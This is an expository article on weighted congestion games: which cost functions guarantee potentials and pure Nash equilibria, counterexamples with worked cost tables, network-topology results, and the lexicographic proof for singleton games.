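As w₂ shrinks to zero, the left side becomes the slope of c at the load L + w₁, and the right side becomes the average slope of c between L and L + w₁. A function whose slope at the end of every interval equals its average slope over the interval must be a straight line. A road that two players can use or avoid, and that a third player always uses, is enough to test the condition at any background load. Restricting the analysis to singleton games therefore does not enlarge either class of cost functions, although singleton games with nondecreasing costs always have a pure equilibrium.

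The affine and exponential classes exclude cost functions that are common in practice. Harks and Klimm note that road-traffic models most often use polynomials of degree 4, and that telecommunication models often use queueing delays of the form 1/(u − x), where u is the capacity of a link. The journey-time formula that Wardrop used in 1952 is also neither affine nor exponential.

The theorems concern guarantees for whole classes of games, so a particular game with other cost functions may still have an exact potential. Harks and colleagues construct one for three players of weights 1, 2 and 5. The only loads that these players can produce on a resource are 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7 and 8, and the cost function has the following values there:

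| Load | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per unit | 0 | 5 | 10 | 8 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The function is far from linear, and it falls between loads of 3 and 5. Yet Rosenthal's sum for all three players is 70 in all six orders, and the sum for each pair does not depend on the order either. Every game with these three players and this cost function therefore has an exact potential, whatever the strategies. This coincidence depends on the weights. The function is 9 at load 4 and 8 at load 5, so if the heaviest player had weight 4 instead of 5, the sum for the players of weight 1 and 4 would be 32 if the lighter one joined first and 44 if the heavier one did.

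Two-player games also allow a weighted potential for more cost functions, because there are no other players whose load could change the ratio between the two players' effects on each other. Harks and colleagues show that a two-player game has a weighted potential whenever each cost function can be obtained from the same strictly monotonic function by rescaling it and adding a constant. This covers two players who share fixed charges in proportion to their weights, since the cost per unit on each resource is then a constant divided by the load.

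In one extension of the model, a player's weight depends on the resource, as when a computing job takes longer on some machines than on others. In another, players choose their own weights, as in *Congestion Games with Variable Demands*. Harks and colleagues show that in both extensions, all games with costs from C have a weighted potential if and only if C contains only affine functions. Exponential costs no longer suffice because a player's constant, 1 − exp(−φw_i), changes with its weight.

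### Changing what the players pay

The potential also depends on how players divide the cost of a resource. In a weighted game, they divide it in proportion to weight. On the road with cost x², the two players have a joint cost of 3 × 3² = 27, and the light player's share is 9 and the heavy player's is 18. Kollias and Roughgarden propose that each player's share be its Shapley value instead, which is the amount the player adds to the joint cost on arrival, averaged over all possible orders of arrival. The light player adds 1 if it arrives first and 27 − 8 = 19 if it arrives second, so its share is 10. The heavy player adds 8 if it arrives first and 26 if it arrives second, so its share is 17.

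With these charges, the sum is 1 + 17 = 18 if the light player joins first and 8 + 10 = 18 if the heavy player does. On separate roads of this kind, the players' joint cost would be 1 + 8 = 9. Sharing one road raises it to 10 + 17 = 27, an increase of 18. The Shapley value splits this increase equally, charging each player 9. Proportional charging assigns 8 to the light player and 10 to the heavy player, and this asymmetry ruled out an exact potential. When the cost function is affine, the two methods give the same payments, which Kollias and Roughgarden offer as the explanation for why affine costs are special.

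Another repair keeps charges proportional to weight but changes the cost functions. *ρ/(1-ε)-approximate pure Nash equilibria algorithms for weighted congestion games and their runtimes* (Ren, Wu and colleagues, 2022) uses a construction by Caragiannis and coauthors that applies to polynomial costs. It replaces the cost per unit, x², with twice the sum of the squares of the players' weights on the road and the product of each pair of players' weights. The new cost per unit is 2 for the light player alone, 8 for the heavy player alone and 2 × (1 + 2 + 4) = 14 for both. The sum is then 2 + 2 × 14 = 30 if the light player is added first and 2 × 8 + 14 = 30 if the heavy player is. Both repairs change what the players pay, so an equilibrium of the repaired game need not be an equilibrium of the original.

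### Unequal players in a continuum

Vehicles in a continuum can also differ in how much they slow traffic. No single lorry affects the load on a road, but a thousand lorries slow traffic more than a thousand cars do. Dupont, Petit and Séguret (2026), in *Non-Potential Congestion Games with a Continuum of Players*, study such differences in a model where each player chooses one resource. A player's cost is the sum of a private cost, which varies from player to player, and a congestion cost, which depends on one or more aggregates. Each aggregate is a total over the players using the resource, with each player weighted according to its characteristics.

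For this model, an exact potential is a function of how the population divides among the resources. When a small group switches, the function must change by the total of the group's cost changes. Dupont and colleagues prove a continuous version of the cycle test, in which the population shifts steadily from one division to a second, then to a third and back to the first. If costs vary continuously along such shifts, an exact potential exists if and only if the cost changes around the cycle add up to zero for every choice of three divisions.

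With smooth costs, the condition is that a small shift by one group must affect the other group's costs as much as the reverse. The players need not be identical. For example, they may congest some players more than others, as long as each pair's effects on each other are equal and the effects add up. The condition also holds if congestion depends only on the number of players at each resource, and the potential is then Beckmann's integral plus a term for the private costs.

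Unequal contributions to the load generally break the symmetry that an exact potential requires. Suppose a car adds 1 to the load on a road and a lorry adds 2, and both take time c(L) to travel it when the total load is L. A small group of extra lorries then delays each car by twice as much as the same number of extra cars delays each lorry. The game therefore has no exact potential in terms of each driver's own travel time, even if c is a straight line.

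Doubling the lorry drivers' costs removes the asymmetry without changing any driver's preferences. When either kind of vehicle joins, the integral of c from zero to the current load then rises by that vehicle's cost in the rescaled game, so the integral is a weighted potential for the original game. Dupont and colleagues note that such a rescaling always works if there is only one aggregate and every player contributes a positive amount to it. Going from cost per unit of weight to total cost in the atomic game is the same step, but there it produces an exact potential for every set of weights only if costs are affine. In the continuum it works for any continuous cost function, because the discrepancy from the order of arrival vanishes.

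Rescaling can fail if there are several aggregates. Suppose drivers choose among three roads, one with a toll booth, one with a bridge and one with a fixed travel time. The delay at the toll booth equals the number of vehicles, so a lorry counts the same as a car. The delay on the bridge equals the total weight, so a lorry counts double. Cars and lorries need the same scaling factor for switches between the fixed road and the toll road, but the lorries' factor must be twice the cars' for switches between the fixed road and the bridge. No rescaling meets both conditions, so this game has no weighted potential. The paper's application, in which drivers of electric vehicles with different energy needs choose among charging stations, also has several aggregates.

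Dupont and colleagues nevertheless prove that a pure equilibrium exists without assuming a potential. Their main assumptions are that congestion costs vary continuously with how players are divided among the resources, and that private costs differ enough that almost no player is indifferent between two resources. They first add a random shock to each player's cost of each resource, so that the probability of choosing a resource varies smoothly with its cost. By a fixed-point theorem, some division of the players is then consistent with the choices it induces. As the shocks shrink to zero, these divisions have a limit point in which almost every player chooses its cheapest resource with certainty. If congestion costs also depend on finitely many aggregates and never fall when an aggregate rises, the equilibrium is unique up to a set of players of measure zero.

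With finitely many players, the same method yields only a mixed equilibrium. In the continuum, a group of similar drivers can split evenly between two roads, with small differences in their private costs determining who takes which. A single atomic player can't split, so if equilibrium requires it to be indifferent between two roads, it may have to choose at random. Harks and Klimm show that in weighted games with three or more players, the only classes of continuous cost functions that guarantee a pure equilibrium are the same affine and exponential classes that guarantee a weighted potential.

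## Weighted games with no pure equilibrium

A weighted game without an exact potential may still have a pure equilibrium. In the previous section's game with one shared road, both players using their private roads is an equilibrium, because those roads are free and neither player has a reason to leave. Other weighted games have no pure equilibrium, because in every pure strategy profile some player can lower its cost by changing strategy.

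### Two players on six roads

According to Harks and Klimm, Rosenthal showed in 1973 that a pure equilibrium may not exist if players control several units of flow and can divide them only into whole units. Milchtaich, in *Network Topology and Equilibrium Existence in Weighted Network Congestion Games* (2015), credits the first example with unsplittable players to Libman and Orda's *Atomic resource sharing in noncooperative networks* (2001). Fotakis and colleagues published another version in 2005. In both examples, players of weight 1 and 2 travel between the same two places, and each road has its own list of costs for loads of 1, 2 and 3. The costs never fall as load rises, but they do not come from a simple formula. Goemans, Mirrokni and Vetta, in *Sink Equilibria and Convergence* (2005), found an example with four routes in which every cost function is a polynomial of degree at most two.

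Milchtaich gives a version with weights 1 and 2 and six roads. Two junctions, U and V, lie between the origin and the destination.

| Road | Cost per unit at load x |
|---|---|
| origin to U | (9/8)x² |
| origin to V | 27 |
| U to V | 15x |
| U to destination | 32 |
| V to destination | 5x |
| origin to destination | 31x |

Each player can go through U only, through V only, along the crossing route (through U and then V) or along the direct road. Whatever the heavy player does, the light player's best response is either the crossing route or the direct road. When the light player takes one of these, the heavy player's best response is to go through U only or through V only. This leaves four profiles that could be equilibria, and in each of them one player would do better by switching routes.

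| Light player | Heavy player | Light player's unit cost | Heavy player's unit cost | Improving move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| crossing | via U | 30.125 | 42.125 | heavy player switches to V and pays 42 |
| crossing | via V | 31.125 | 42 | light player switches to the direct road and pays 31 |
| direct | via V | 31 | 37 | heavy player switches to U and pays 36.5 |
| direct | via U | 31 | 36.5 | light player switches to the crossing route and pays 30.125 |

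The last move returns the players to the first row. The crossing route shares its first road with the route via U and its last road with the route via V. Meeting the heavy player adds 9 to the light player's cost on the first road and 10 on the last, so the light player prefers to meet it on the first. The heavy player prefers to meet on the last road, where the light player adds 5 to the heavy player's cost instead of 5.625.

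The changes in total cost around the cycle are −0.25, −0.125, −1 and −0.875. They sum to −2.25, whereas an exact potential would require them to sum to zero. The whole discrepancy comes from the road with the quadratic cost.

The game has no pure equilibrium only when the coefficient of x², here 9/8, is strictly between 10/9 and 11/9. At 10/9, the first row of the table becomes an equilibrium, because the heavy player's cost is 42 on either route. At 11/9 or more, the game has an equilibrium with the light player on the direct road.

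If players keep switching to their best available route, they go round the cycle forever. Goemans and colleagues use the term sink equilibrium for a set of profiles like these four, where best responses can lead from any profile in the set to any other but never out of the set. Every finite game has at least one sink equilibrium. A pure equilibrium is a sink equilibrium with a single profile if no best response leads away from it.

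### Three players and a cubic cost

The six-road example uses several different cost functions. Harks and Klimm constructed a game with six resources and three players that has no pure equilibrium even though every resource has the same per-unit cost function, x³.

| Player | Weight | Strategy A | Strategy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | resources 1, 2, 3 | resources 4, 5, 6 |
| 2 | 2 | resources 1, 2, 4 | resources 3, 5, 6 |
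| 3 | 1 | resources 3, 4 | none |

Player 3 has only one strategy, which adds 1 to the load on each of resources 3 and 4. The other two players can produce four profiles.

| Player 1 | Player 2 | Loads on resources 1 to 6 | Player 1's unit cost | Player 2's unit cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 3, 3, 2, 3, 0, 0 | 27 + 27 + 8 = 62 | 27 + 27 + 27 = 81 |
| A | B | 1, 1, 4, 1, 2, 2 | 1 + 1 + 64 = 66 | 64 + 8 + 8 = 80 |
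| B | B | 0, 0, 3, 2, 3, 3 | 8 + 27 + 27 = 62 | 27 + 27 + 27 = 81 |
| B | A | 2, 2, 1, 4, 1, 1 | 64 + 1 + 1 = 66 | 8 + 8 + 64 = 80 |

Suppose players 1 and 2 both start with strategy A. Player 2 switches to B, which lowers its unit cost from 81 to 80 but raises player 1's from 62 to 66. Player 1 follows to B, which lowers its cost back to 62 and raises player 2's back to 81. Player 2 then returns to A for a cost of 80, and player 1 follows again for a cost of 62. This improvement cycle contains every profile of the game, so the game has no pure equilibrium.

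When players 1 and 2 choose the same letter, they share two resources, and each also shares a separate resource with player 3. When they choose different letters, all three players share one resource, which has a load of 4 and a cost of 64, and players 1 and 2 each have two other resources to themselves. Each of these unshared resources has a cost of 1 for player 1 and 8 for player 2, who is heavier. Switching from different letters to the same letter lowers player 1's cost more than player 2's by avoiding the crowded resource, but it also raises player 1's cost more because the two players now share two resources. The reduction exceeds the increase for player 1 but not for player 2.

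### From one game to all cost functions

Harks and Klimm asked which cost functions always guarantee a pure equilibrium, and began with costs that both rise and fall. For example, two identical bus services might run too rarely when they have few passengers and become crowded when they have many. Suppose each service costs 5 per unit of weight at load 1, 1 at load 2 and 3 at load 3. A player of weight 1 has a unit cost of 5 alone and 3 when sharing, so it prefers to share. A player of weight 2 has a unit cost of 1 alone and 3 when sharing, so it prefers to be alone. If each must choose one of the two services, one of them always gains by switching, so no pure equilibrium exists. If their weights were equal, both players would prefer to share or both would prefer to be alone, and a pure equilibrium would exist in either case.

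Harks and Klimm's Monotonicity Lemma shows that the same thing can happen with any continuous cost function that is not monotonic, meaning it rises in some places and falls in others. Suppose, for example, that the cost has risen above its value at zero load and begins to fall at load x, and that one player has weight x and the other a very small weight. The large player's cost falls slightly if the small player joins it. The small player's cost is close to the zero-load value if it is alone and much higher if it joins the large player. The large player therefore gains by joining the small one, which then gains by leaving.

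This lemma applies to the combination 2x³ − (x + 1)³, which falls from −6 at load 1 to −11 at load 2, then rises to −10 at load 3. It does not apply directly to x³, which only rises. No resource in the six-resource game has this combination as its cost, but players 1 and 2 have the same incentives as if they were choosing between two resources that did. Going from different letters to the same letter changes player 1's unit cost by 62 − 66 = −4, which equals −10 − (−6), and player 2's by 81 − 80 = 1, which equals −10 − (−11).

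The same construction works for any sum of cost functions with positive or negative integer coefficients, including functions shifted to the left, such as (x + 1)³. The two main players share the resources for the positive terms in one kind of profile and those for the negative terms in the other. A coefficient of 2 means two copies of the resource. Players with only one strategy, like player 3, provide the shifts. Therefore, if a set of cost functions guarantees a pure equilibrium in every game, all these combinations must be monotonic. Harks and Klimm call this the Extended Monotonicity Lemma.

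This condition is very restrictive. Take a nonconstant cost function c and its shifted version c(x + δ), and compare how much each has changed since x = 0. If the ratio between these changes were different at two loads, we could choose a fraction p/q between the two ratios. The combination q c(x + δ) − p c(x) would then be above its starting value at one load and below it at the other, so it would not be monotonic. The ratio must therefore be a constant a, which means that

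c(x + δ) = a c(x) + b

for some constant b. If we apply this equation at two successive steps of length δ and subtract, b cancels:

c(x + 2δ) − c(x + δ) = a [c(x + δ) − c(x)].

Each increase is therefore *a* times the one before. As in the previous section, this leaves only affine and exponential functions. The argument works for every step length, however short, so continuity extends the result to all loads.

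All exponential functions in the set must also have the same exponent. Combining two different cost functions without a shift shows that, unless one is constant, each must be a multiple of the other plus a constant. Two exponentials with different exponents fail this condition, and so do an exponential and a sloping straight line.

The resulting theorem is that, for any set C of continuous cost functions, every weighted game with costs from C has a pure equilibrium if and only if C contains only affine functions or only functions of the form a exp(φx) + b with the same φ. These are the classes that guarantee a weighted potential, so any set of continuous cost functions that guarantees a pure equilibrium in every weighted game also guarantees the finite improvement property. The theorem still holds when restricted to games with three players.

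### The two-player theorem

The proof for three players uses a third player to shift a cost function. Without that player, more cost functions guarantee an equilibrium. Harks and Klimm proved that a set C of continuous functions guarantees a pure equilibrium in every two-player weighted game if and only if two conditions hold:

- every function in C is monotonic;
- any two nonconstant functions c₁ and c₂ in C satisfy c₁(x) = a c₂(x) + b for some constants a and b.

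Two players therefore always have an equilibrium if each resource's cost is a multiple of x³ plus a constant. They also have one if they share fixed charges in proportion to their weights, which Anshelevich and coauthors had already proved. The early two-player counterexamples are consistent with this result because they use cost functions of different shapes.

One of Milchtaich's examples shows that combining two shapes of cost function can rule out a pure equilibrium. There are two roads with cost √x and two with cost 0.35x, and the players have weights 1 and 2. Suppose that each player has two strategies, each pairing one square-root road with one linear road, arranged so that the players always share exactly one road. If they share a square-root road, the light player's cost is √3 + 0.35 ≈ 2.08 and the heavy player's is √3 + 0.7 ≈ 2.43. If they share a linear road, the light player's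 cost is 1 + 1.05 = 2.05 and the heavy player's is √2 + 1.05 ≈ 2.46. The light player therefore prefers to share a linear road, and the heavy player prefers to share a square-root road. Either player can change which kind they share by switching strategies, so one of them always gains by switching and no pure equilibrium exists.

To prove that the two conditions are sufficient, Harks and Klimm take a nonconstant function c from C and compare its values at the three possible loads: the lighter player's weight, the heavier player's weight and their sum. If all three values are different, the game has a weighted potential. If c has the same value at the two individual weights, each resource costs the same whichever player uses it alone, and the game is equivalent to a unit-weight game. In the remaining case, c has the same value at the heavier player's weight and at the joint load, so the heavier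 player's cost does not depend on what the lighter one does. If we rank profiles first by the heavier player's cost and then by the lighter player's, every improving move goes down the ranking. In all three cases, improving moves must end at an equilibrium.

### What the theorems imply for particular games

If a set of cost functions fails these tests, at least one game with those costs has no pure equilibrium, but many others may still have one. In the cubic game, for example, if player 2's weight is 1 instead of 2, players 1 and 2 each pay 24 when they choose the same letter and 29 when they choose different letters, so any profile with matching letters is an equilibrium. If player 2's weight is 3, both prefer different letters, which lower player 1's cost from 136 to 127 and player 2's from 192 to 179. Of these three weights, only 2 leaves the game without a pure equilibrium, because one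 player then prefers matching letters and the other prefers different ones.

Harks and Klimm point out that fourth-power road delays fail the test for three players. We can adapt the cubic game to the delay x⁴ by using eight roads and giving player 3 weight 1.1. Players 1 and 2, with weights 1 and 2, now share three roads when they choose the same letter. When they choose different letters, they share one road, which player 3 also uses. Player 1's delay is about 262 with the same letter and 286 with different letters, while player 2's is about 335 and 331. Player 1 therefore prefers the same letter and player 2 prefers different letters, so the game has no pure equilibrium. Adding the same fixed travel time to every road would not create one, because each strategy of players 1 and 2 contains four roads.

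Games with queueing delays of the form 1/(u − x) may also lack a pure equilibrium. If every link has the same capacity u, two players always have a pure equilibrium, but three may not. If capacities differ, even two players may have none, because the delay functions are not multiples of each other plus a constant.

With either kind of delay, a continuum of drivers or data packets would still have an equilibrium, since both functions are continuous.

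### Restricting strategies to routes through a network

In the cubic game, a strategy is an arbitrary set of resources. In a network, the resources must join end to end to form a route, and joining them may also create routes that the example was not meant to include. Harks and Klimm showed that both theorems still hold on networks of one-way roads, provided that all costs are continuous and strictly positive and players may have different origins and destinations. They connect the resources so that the main players' intended strategies become routes. Where the third player's route opens up a shortcut for the others, they make the connecting stretch long enough that the others never want to use it. This would not work with negative costs, because players would then look for long routes.

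For networks of two-way roads, Harks and Klimm proved the same results for two players and for four or more, but left the case of three players open. When all players have the same origin and destination, they determined which cost functions guarantee the finite improvement property, but not which ones guarantee a pure equilibrium. The two classes of functions must differ, because a pure equilibrium exists whenever every cost is positive and never rises with load, even if the functions are neither affine nor exponential. To see this, suppose all players take the route that is cheapest when everyone uses it. A player who switched to another route would be alone on every road that was new to it. Each of those roads would cost at least as much as it would if everyone used it, so the player would not gain.

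Milchtaich asked which network shapes guarantee a pure equilibrium for every choice of weights and nondecreasing cost functions. In this model, all players have the same origin and destination, but a road may be open to only some of them. Each road is one-way, and a heavier player never has more routes than a lighter one.

Any number of parallel roads between the origin and destination guarantees an equilibrium. So do four other basic shapes:

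- two parallel roads that meet a common road at their far end, with a separate direct road from the origin to the destination;
- the same shape reversed, with the common road at the start;
- the same shape with a common road at both ends;
- the Wheatstone network, which consists of two routes with a crossing road between their midpoints.

Dividing a road into several segments preserves the guarantee, as does connecting several of these networks one after another. No other network guarantees an equilibrium. Adding one road between existing junctions to any of the four basic shapes removes the guarantee.

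The six-road network at the start of this section is a Wheatstone network with an additional direct road. Without the direct road, the light player would stay on the crossing route at a cost of 31.125, and the heavy player would go via V at a cost of 42. Neither could do better by switching routes.

Another network shows how an additional road can cause trouble for three players. Two parallel roads lead to a junction, and two more lead from it to the destination. This network guarantees an equilibrium because it consists of two sets of parallel roads in sequence. Milchtaich adds a direct road from the origin to the destination, with a cost of 4 times its load, and gives the three players weights of 1, 2 and 2. The other roads have the following costs:

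| Road | Users | Cost per unit |
|---|---|---|
| first road to the junction | players 1 and 3 | 1, 2 or 8 at loads 1, 2 or 3 |
| second road to the junction | player 2 | 3 |
| first road from the junction | players 1 and 2 | 2, 10 or 12 at loads 1, 2 or 3 |
| second road from the junction | player 3 | 9 |

Player 1 prefers the route through the junction exactly when player 2 takes the direct road. If player 2 takes the direct road and player 3 goes through the junction, player 1's delay is 8 + 2 = 10 through the junction and 12 on the direct road. If player 2 goes through the junction and player 3 takes the direct road, player 1's delay is 1 + 12 = 13 through the junction and still 12 on the direct road. Player 2 responds to player 3 in the same way, and player 3 to player 1, so each player prefers the opposite choice from the next player in the circle. With three players and only two choices,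 at least one player always makes the same choice as the next and can reduce their delay by switching, so the game has no pure equilibrium.

Milchtaich showed that the only networks that guarantee improving moves will end are sets of parallel roads, possibly with a single road before them, after them or both. Two pairs of parallel roads in sequence do not guarantee this. In the earlier example with square-root and linear costs, suppose each road in the first pair has cost √x, each road in the second has cost 0.35x, and players can combine any road from the first pair with any from the second. They can now avoid each other completely, which gives four pure equilibria. But if they start on a shared road and use only their original strategies, their improving moves still cycle.

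More networks guarantee an equilibrium if every player can use every road, as in *The Equilibrium Existence Problem in Finite Network Congestion Games*. The six-road network still does not, because the first example has no equilibrium even though both players can use all six roads. When Milchtaich's 2015 paper appeared, it was still unknown whether several other networks guarantee an equilibrium in this setting.

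### Every finite game as a weighted game

Unit-weight games can represent only games that have an exact potential. Milchtaich states a theorem from an earlier paper that every finite game is equivalent to a weighted congestion game on some network with one origin and one destination. Equivalent games have the same players, strategies and payoffs, apart from the names of the players and strategies. The costs in the network may be negative, but they never fall as load rises.

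A small example shows where this flexibility comes from. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ, so no pure equilibrium exists. We can reproduce these preferences with the four-road arrangement from the square-root cost example. Two of the roads now cost 0 at loads 1 and 2, and 1 at load 3. The other two cost 0 at load 1, and 2 at loads 2 and 3.

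If players of weight 1 and 2 share a road of the first kind, the light player's cost is 1 and the heavy player's is 3. If they share a road of the second kind, each has a cost of 2. The light player wants to share the first kind and the heavy player wants to share the second. Sharing the first kind of road adds 1 to each player's cost, while sharing the second adds 2 to the light player's cost and nothing to the heavy player's. Players of equal weight affect each other's costs equally, so unit-weight games cannot represent matching pennies.

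Weighted games can represent every finite game, so knowing only that a game has this form gives no information about whether it has a pure equilibrium. Finding out requires more information about its costs, its strategies or the shape of its network, and even then the answer can be computationally hard to find. Some networks guarantee a pure equilibrium, but a game on a network without this guarantee may still have an obvious one. In one of Milchtaich's examples, two players have two routes each, and each player has a route that is better whatever the other does. The game therefore has a pure equilibrium, but no network that guarantees one can represent it.

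## When each player uses a single resource

Every game without a pure equilibrium in the previous section has strategies that combine several resources, except the game with two bus services, whose cost first fell and then rose with load. In a singleton game, where each player uses only one resource, a pure equilibrium exists if costs never fall as load rises, whatever the weights and the shapes of the cost functions.

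An exact potential cannot explain this, because even small singleton games may lack one. Suppose players of weight 1 and 2 choose between two resources that each cost x² per unit of weight at load x. Both start on the first resource. The light player moves to the second, the heavy player follows, the light player returns, and the heavy player returns. The movers' total costs change by −8, +10, −8 and +10. These changes sum to 4 rather than zero, so the game fails the cycle test. Yet the players are in equilibrium whenever they use different resources. The light player's unit cost is then 1 and the heavy player's is 4, and either player's would rise to 9 if they joined the other.

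### The dictionary-order proof

In the proof, we compare lists of all the players' unit costs, sorted from highest to lowest, rather than the sums of those costs. We order the lists as a dictionary orders words, so the list with the smaller number at the first place where they differ is lower. For example, (9, 9, 9) is lower than (10, 4, 1), although its sum is larger.

Suppose a player moves from resource e, where its unit cost is p, to resource f, where its unit cost is a smaller number q. The players who remain on e also had unit cost p, and their cost cannot rise. The unit cost of the players already on f may rise, but only to q, which is less than p. Everyone else's cost stays the same. The entries above p are therefore unchanged, and at least one fewer entry equals p, so the new list is lower. Since every improving move lowers the list and the game has finitely many profiles, improving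 moves must end at a pure equilibrium.

In *Strong Nash Equilibria in Games with the Lexicographical Improvement Property*, Harks, Klimm and Möhring (2009) credit this kind of argument to work by Even-Dar et al. and Fabrikant et al. on jobs choosing machines.

In the following example, players of weight 1, 2 and 3 each choose one of three resources. At load x, resource A costs x², B costs 3x, and C costs 20. The player of weight 1 starts on C, the player of weight 2 on B, and the player of weight 3 on A.

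| Move | Unit costs of the players of weight 1, 2 and 3 | Sorted list | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | 20, 6, 9 | (20, 9, 6) | 35 |
| weight 1 moves from C to A | 16, 6, 16 | (16, 16, 6) | 38 |
| weight 3 moves from A to B | 1, 15, 15 | (15, 15, 1) | 31 |
| weight 2 moves from B to A | 9, 9, 9 | (9, 9, 9) | 27 |

The last profile is an equilibrium. The first move raises the sum of the unit costs, because the heaviest player's unit cost rises by more than the lightest player's falls, but the move still lowers the list. The lightest player could have lowered its cost further by moving to B, but the proof covers every improving move.

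The list must contain unit costs. If it contained total costs, the first move would change it from (27, 20, 12) to (48, 16, 12), which is higher. Players on the same resource have the same unit cost but different total costs, so a light player who joins a resource can raise a heavy player's total cost far above the light player's own previous total cost.

The list can also be turned into a single number by raising each cost to the same power and adding the results. Harks and colleagues show that if every improving move lowers such a list of nonnegative costs, it also lowers this sum for some sufficiently large power. In the example, the third power is large enough, and the sum falls from 8,945 to 8,408, then to 6,751, and finally to 2,187.

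The same reasoning shows that a profile with the lowest possible list is a strong equilibrium, meaning that no group of players can change strategies together so that every member gains. Suppose a group makes such a move, and let p be the highest unit cost of any member beforehand. If a player's unit cost rises, some member of the group must have joined that player's resource. The two now have the same unit cost, which is lower than the member's previous one and so lower than p. The move therefore lowers the list, so the original list was not the lowest possible.

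The proof does not depend on comparing the players' weights, so it also covers players whose weight depends on the resource. However, the equilibrium may not be unique. If players of weight 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2 choose between two resources whose costs equal their loads, one equilibrium puts the two heavier players together, with loads of 6 and 6. Another puts weights 3, 2 and 2 on one resource and 3 and 2 on the other, with loads of 7 and 5. For a continuum of players, Gonczarowski and Tennenholtz (2016) prove in *A Hydraulic Approach to Equilibria of Resource Selection Games* that, in a singleton game with nondecreasing costs, each resource's cost is the same in every equilibrium and every equilibrium is strong.

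### Why the proof fails for combined resources

When strategies contain several resources, two players may share one resource and still have different unit costs, because the rest of their strategies differ. A newcomer can then push another player's cost above the newcomer's own previous cost. Ackermann, Röglin and Vöcking, in *Pure Nash Equilibria in Player-Specific and Weighted Congestion Games* (2006), give a two-player game in which this happens. A heavy player of weight 2 uses either A alone or B and C together. A light player of weight 1 uses either B alone or A and C together. After division by a common factor, the costs are:

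| Resource | Load 1 | Load 2 | Load 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 20 | 21 |
| B | 5 | 12 | 15 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 10 |

In each of the four profiles, one player gains by switching:

| Heavy player | Light player | Heavy player's unit cost | Light player's unit cost | Improving move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 20 | 5 | heavy player switches to B and C and pays 19 |
| B and C | B | 19 | 15 | light player switches to A and C and pays 11 |
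| B and C | A and C | 22 | 11 | heavy player switches to A and pays 21 |
| A | A and C | 21 | 24 | light player switches to B and pays 5 |

The second move raises the list from (19, 15) to (22, 11). When the light player leaves B for A and C, the heavy player's cost falls by 3 on B but rises by 6 on C. The heavy player's cost on C is now 10, which is below the light player's previous cost of 15, but its cost of 12 on B brings its total to 22.

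The problem arises from adding the costs of the resources. In a bottleneck game, a player's cost is instead the cost of the most expensive resource in its strategy. This can be a reasonable measure for data networks, where the most congested link largely determines performance. Suppose a player switches strategies to lower its bottleneck cost, and this raises another player's bottleneck cost. The other player's new bottleneck must be a resource that the switching player has just joined. That resource costs no more than the switching player's new bottleneck, which costs less than its old one. Harks and colleagues show that the dictionary-order proof therefore works for any strategies. In the example, the third profile becomes an equilibrium, with bottleneck costs of 12 for the heavy player and 10 for the light one.

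### Mixing rising and falling costs

Harks and Klimm point out that a similar proof works, with the list sorted from lowest to highest, if every cost falls or stays constant as load rises. Suppose a player moves from a cost of p to a lower cost of q. The players it leaves behind now have costs of at least p. The players it joins had costs of at least q before the move and have a cost of exactly q afterwards. The entries below q stay the same and at least one more entry equals q, so the list falls.

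Neither order works if some costs rise and others fall. Harks and Klimm give an example with three resources and players of weight 1, 2 and 4.

| Load | Unit cost on F | Unit cost on G | Unit cost on H |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| 6 | 3 | 0 | 4 |

The player of weight 1 can use G or H, the player of weight 2 can use F or G, and the player of weight 4 can use F or H.

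On G, the player of weight 1 has a cost of 5 alone and 1 with the player of weight 2. On H, its cost is 2 or 4, so it prefers G exactly when the player of weight 2 is on G. The player of weight 2 has a cost of 1 on G, whether or not it is alone. On F, its cost is 0 alone and 3 with the player of weight 4, so it prefers G exactly when the player of weight 4 is on F. The player of weight 4 has a cost of 3 on F, whether or not it is alone. On H, its cost is 2 alone and 4 with the player of weight 1, so it prefers F exactly when the player of weight 1 is on H.

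Suppose an equilibrium has the player of weight 1 on H. Then the player of weight 4 is on F and the player of weight 2 is on G, so the player of weight 1 would prefer G, a contradiction. Suppose instead that the player of weight 1 is on G. Then the player of weight 2 must also be on G, which requires the player of weight 4 to be on F. But the player of weight 4 is on F only if the player of weight 1 is on H, which is again a contradiction. The game therefore has no pure equilibrium.

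The restrictions on choices matter here because, if all three players could use every resource and G still cost 0 at load 7, everyone using G would be an equilibrium. Harks and Klimm prove that a singleton game always has a pure equilibrium if all players have the same choices and each cost function either never falls or never rises.

To find one, they start with all players on the falling-cost resource that is cheapest when everyone uses it. If anyone gains by leaving for a rising-cost resource, the lightest player does, because it adds the least to the load there. After that player moves, the players on the rising-cost resources make improving moves among themselves until they settle. The remaining players then gather on whichever falling-cost resource is now cheapest. The process repeats until nobody gains by leaving. No player wants to return, because each departure makes the falling-cost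 resources less attractive. The last player to leave is the heaviest of those who left, so its return would reduce the cost there the most, and if it would not gain by returning, neither would the lighter ones.

Two players always have a pure equilibrium under the same condition on costs, even if they have different resources to choose from. But their improving moves may cycle. Harks and Klimm construct a cycle of eight moves for players of weights 1 and 2 with five resources, only one of which has a falling cost. The game has an equilibrium outside the cycle.

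### Players who value resources differently

The dictionary-order proof also assumes that all users of a resource have the same unit cost. Milchtaich's 1996 paper on player-specific payoffs, the source of an earlier example of an improvement cycle, removed this assumption. One application is animals choosing where to feed. In an experiment by Milinsky, six sticklebacks fed from the two ends of a tank and, on average, divided themselves in proportion to the food supply at each end. Fish may differ in which food they prefer or how much they care about predators, so the same crowding may affect them differently.

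Milchtaich proved that a singleton game with equal weights always has a pure equilibrium, even if each player has its own nondecreasing cost functions. The proof adds the players one at a time. Each new player chooses the resource that is best for them, which then has one more user than in the previous equilibrium. If one of that resource's users would now gain by leaving, that user moves to the resource that is best for them, which then has the extra user, and so on.

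Throughout this chain, only one resource has an extra user. When a player chooses a new resource, that resource's count includes the extra user, and every other resource has its old number of users. Later moves can only lower the cost of the chosen resource and raise the cost of the others, so the player has no reason to move again. The chain therefore ends after at most one move per player. Adding all n players takes at most n(n + 1)/2 steps.

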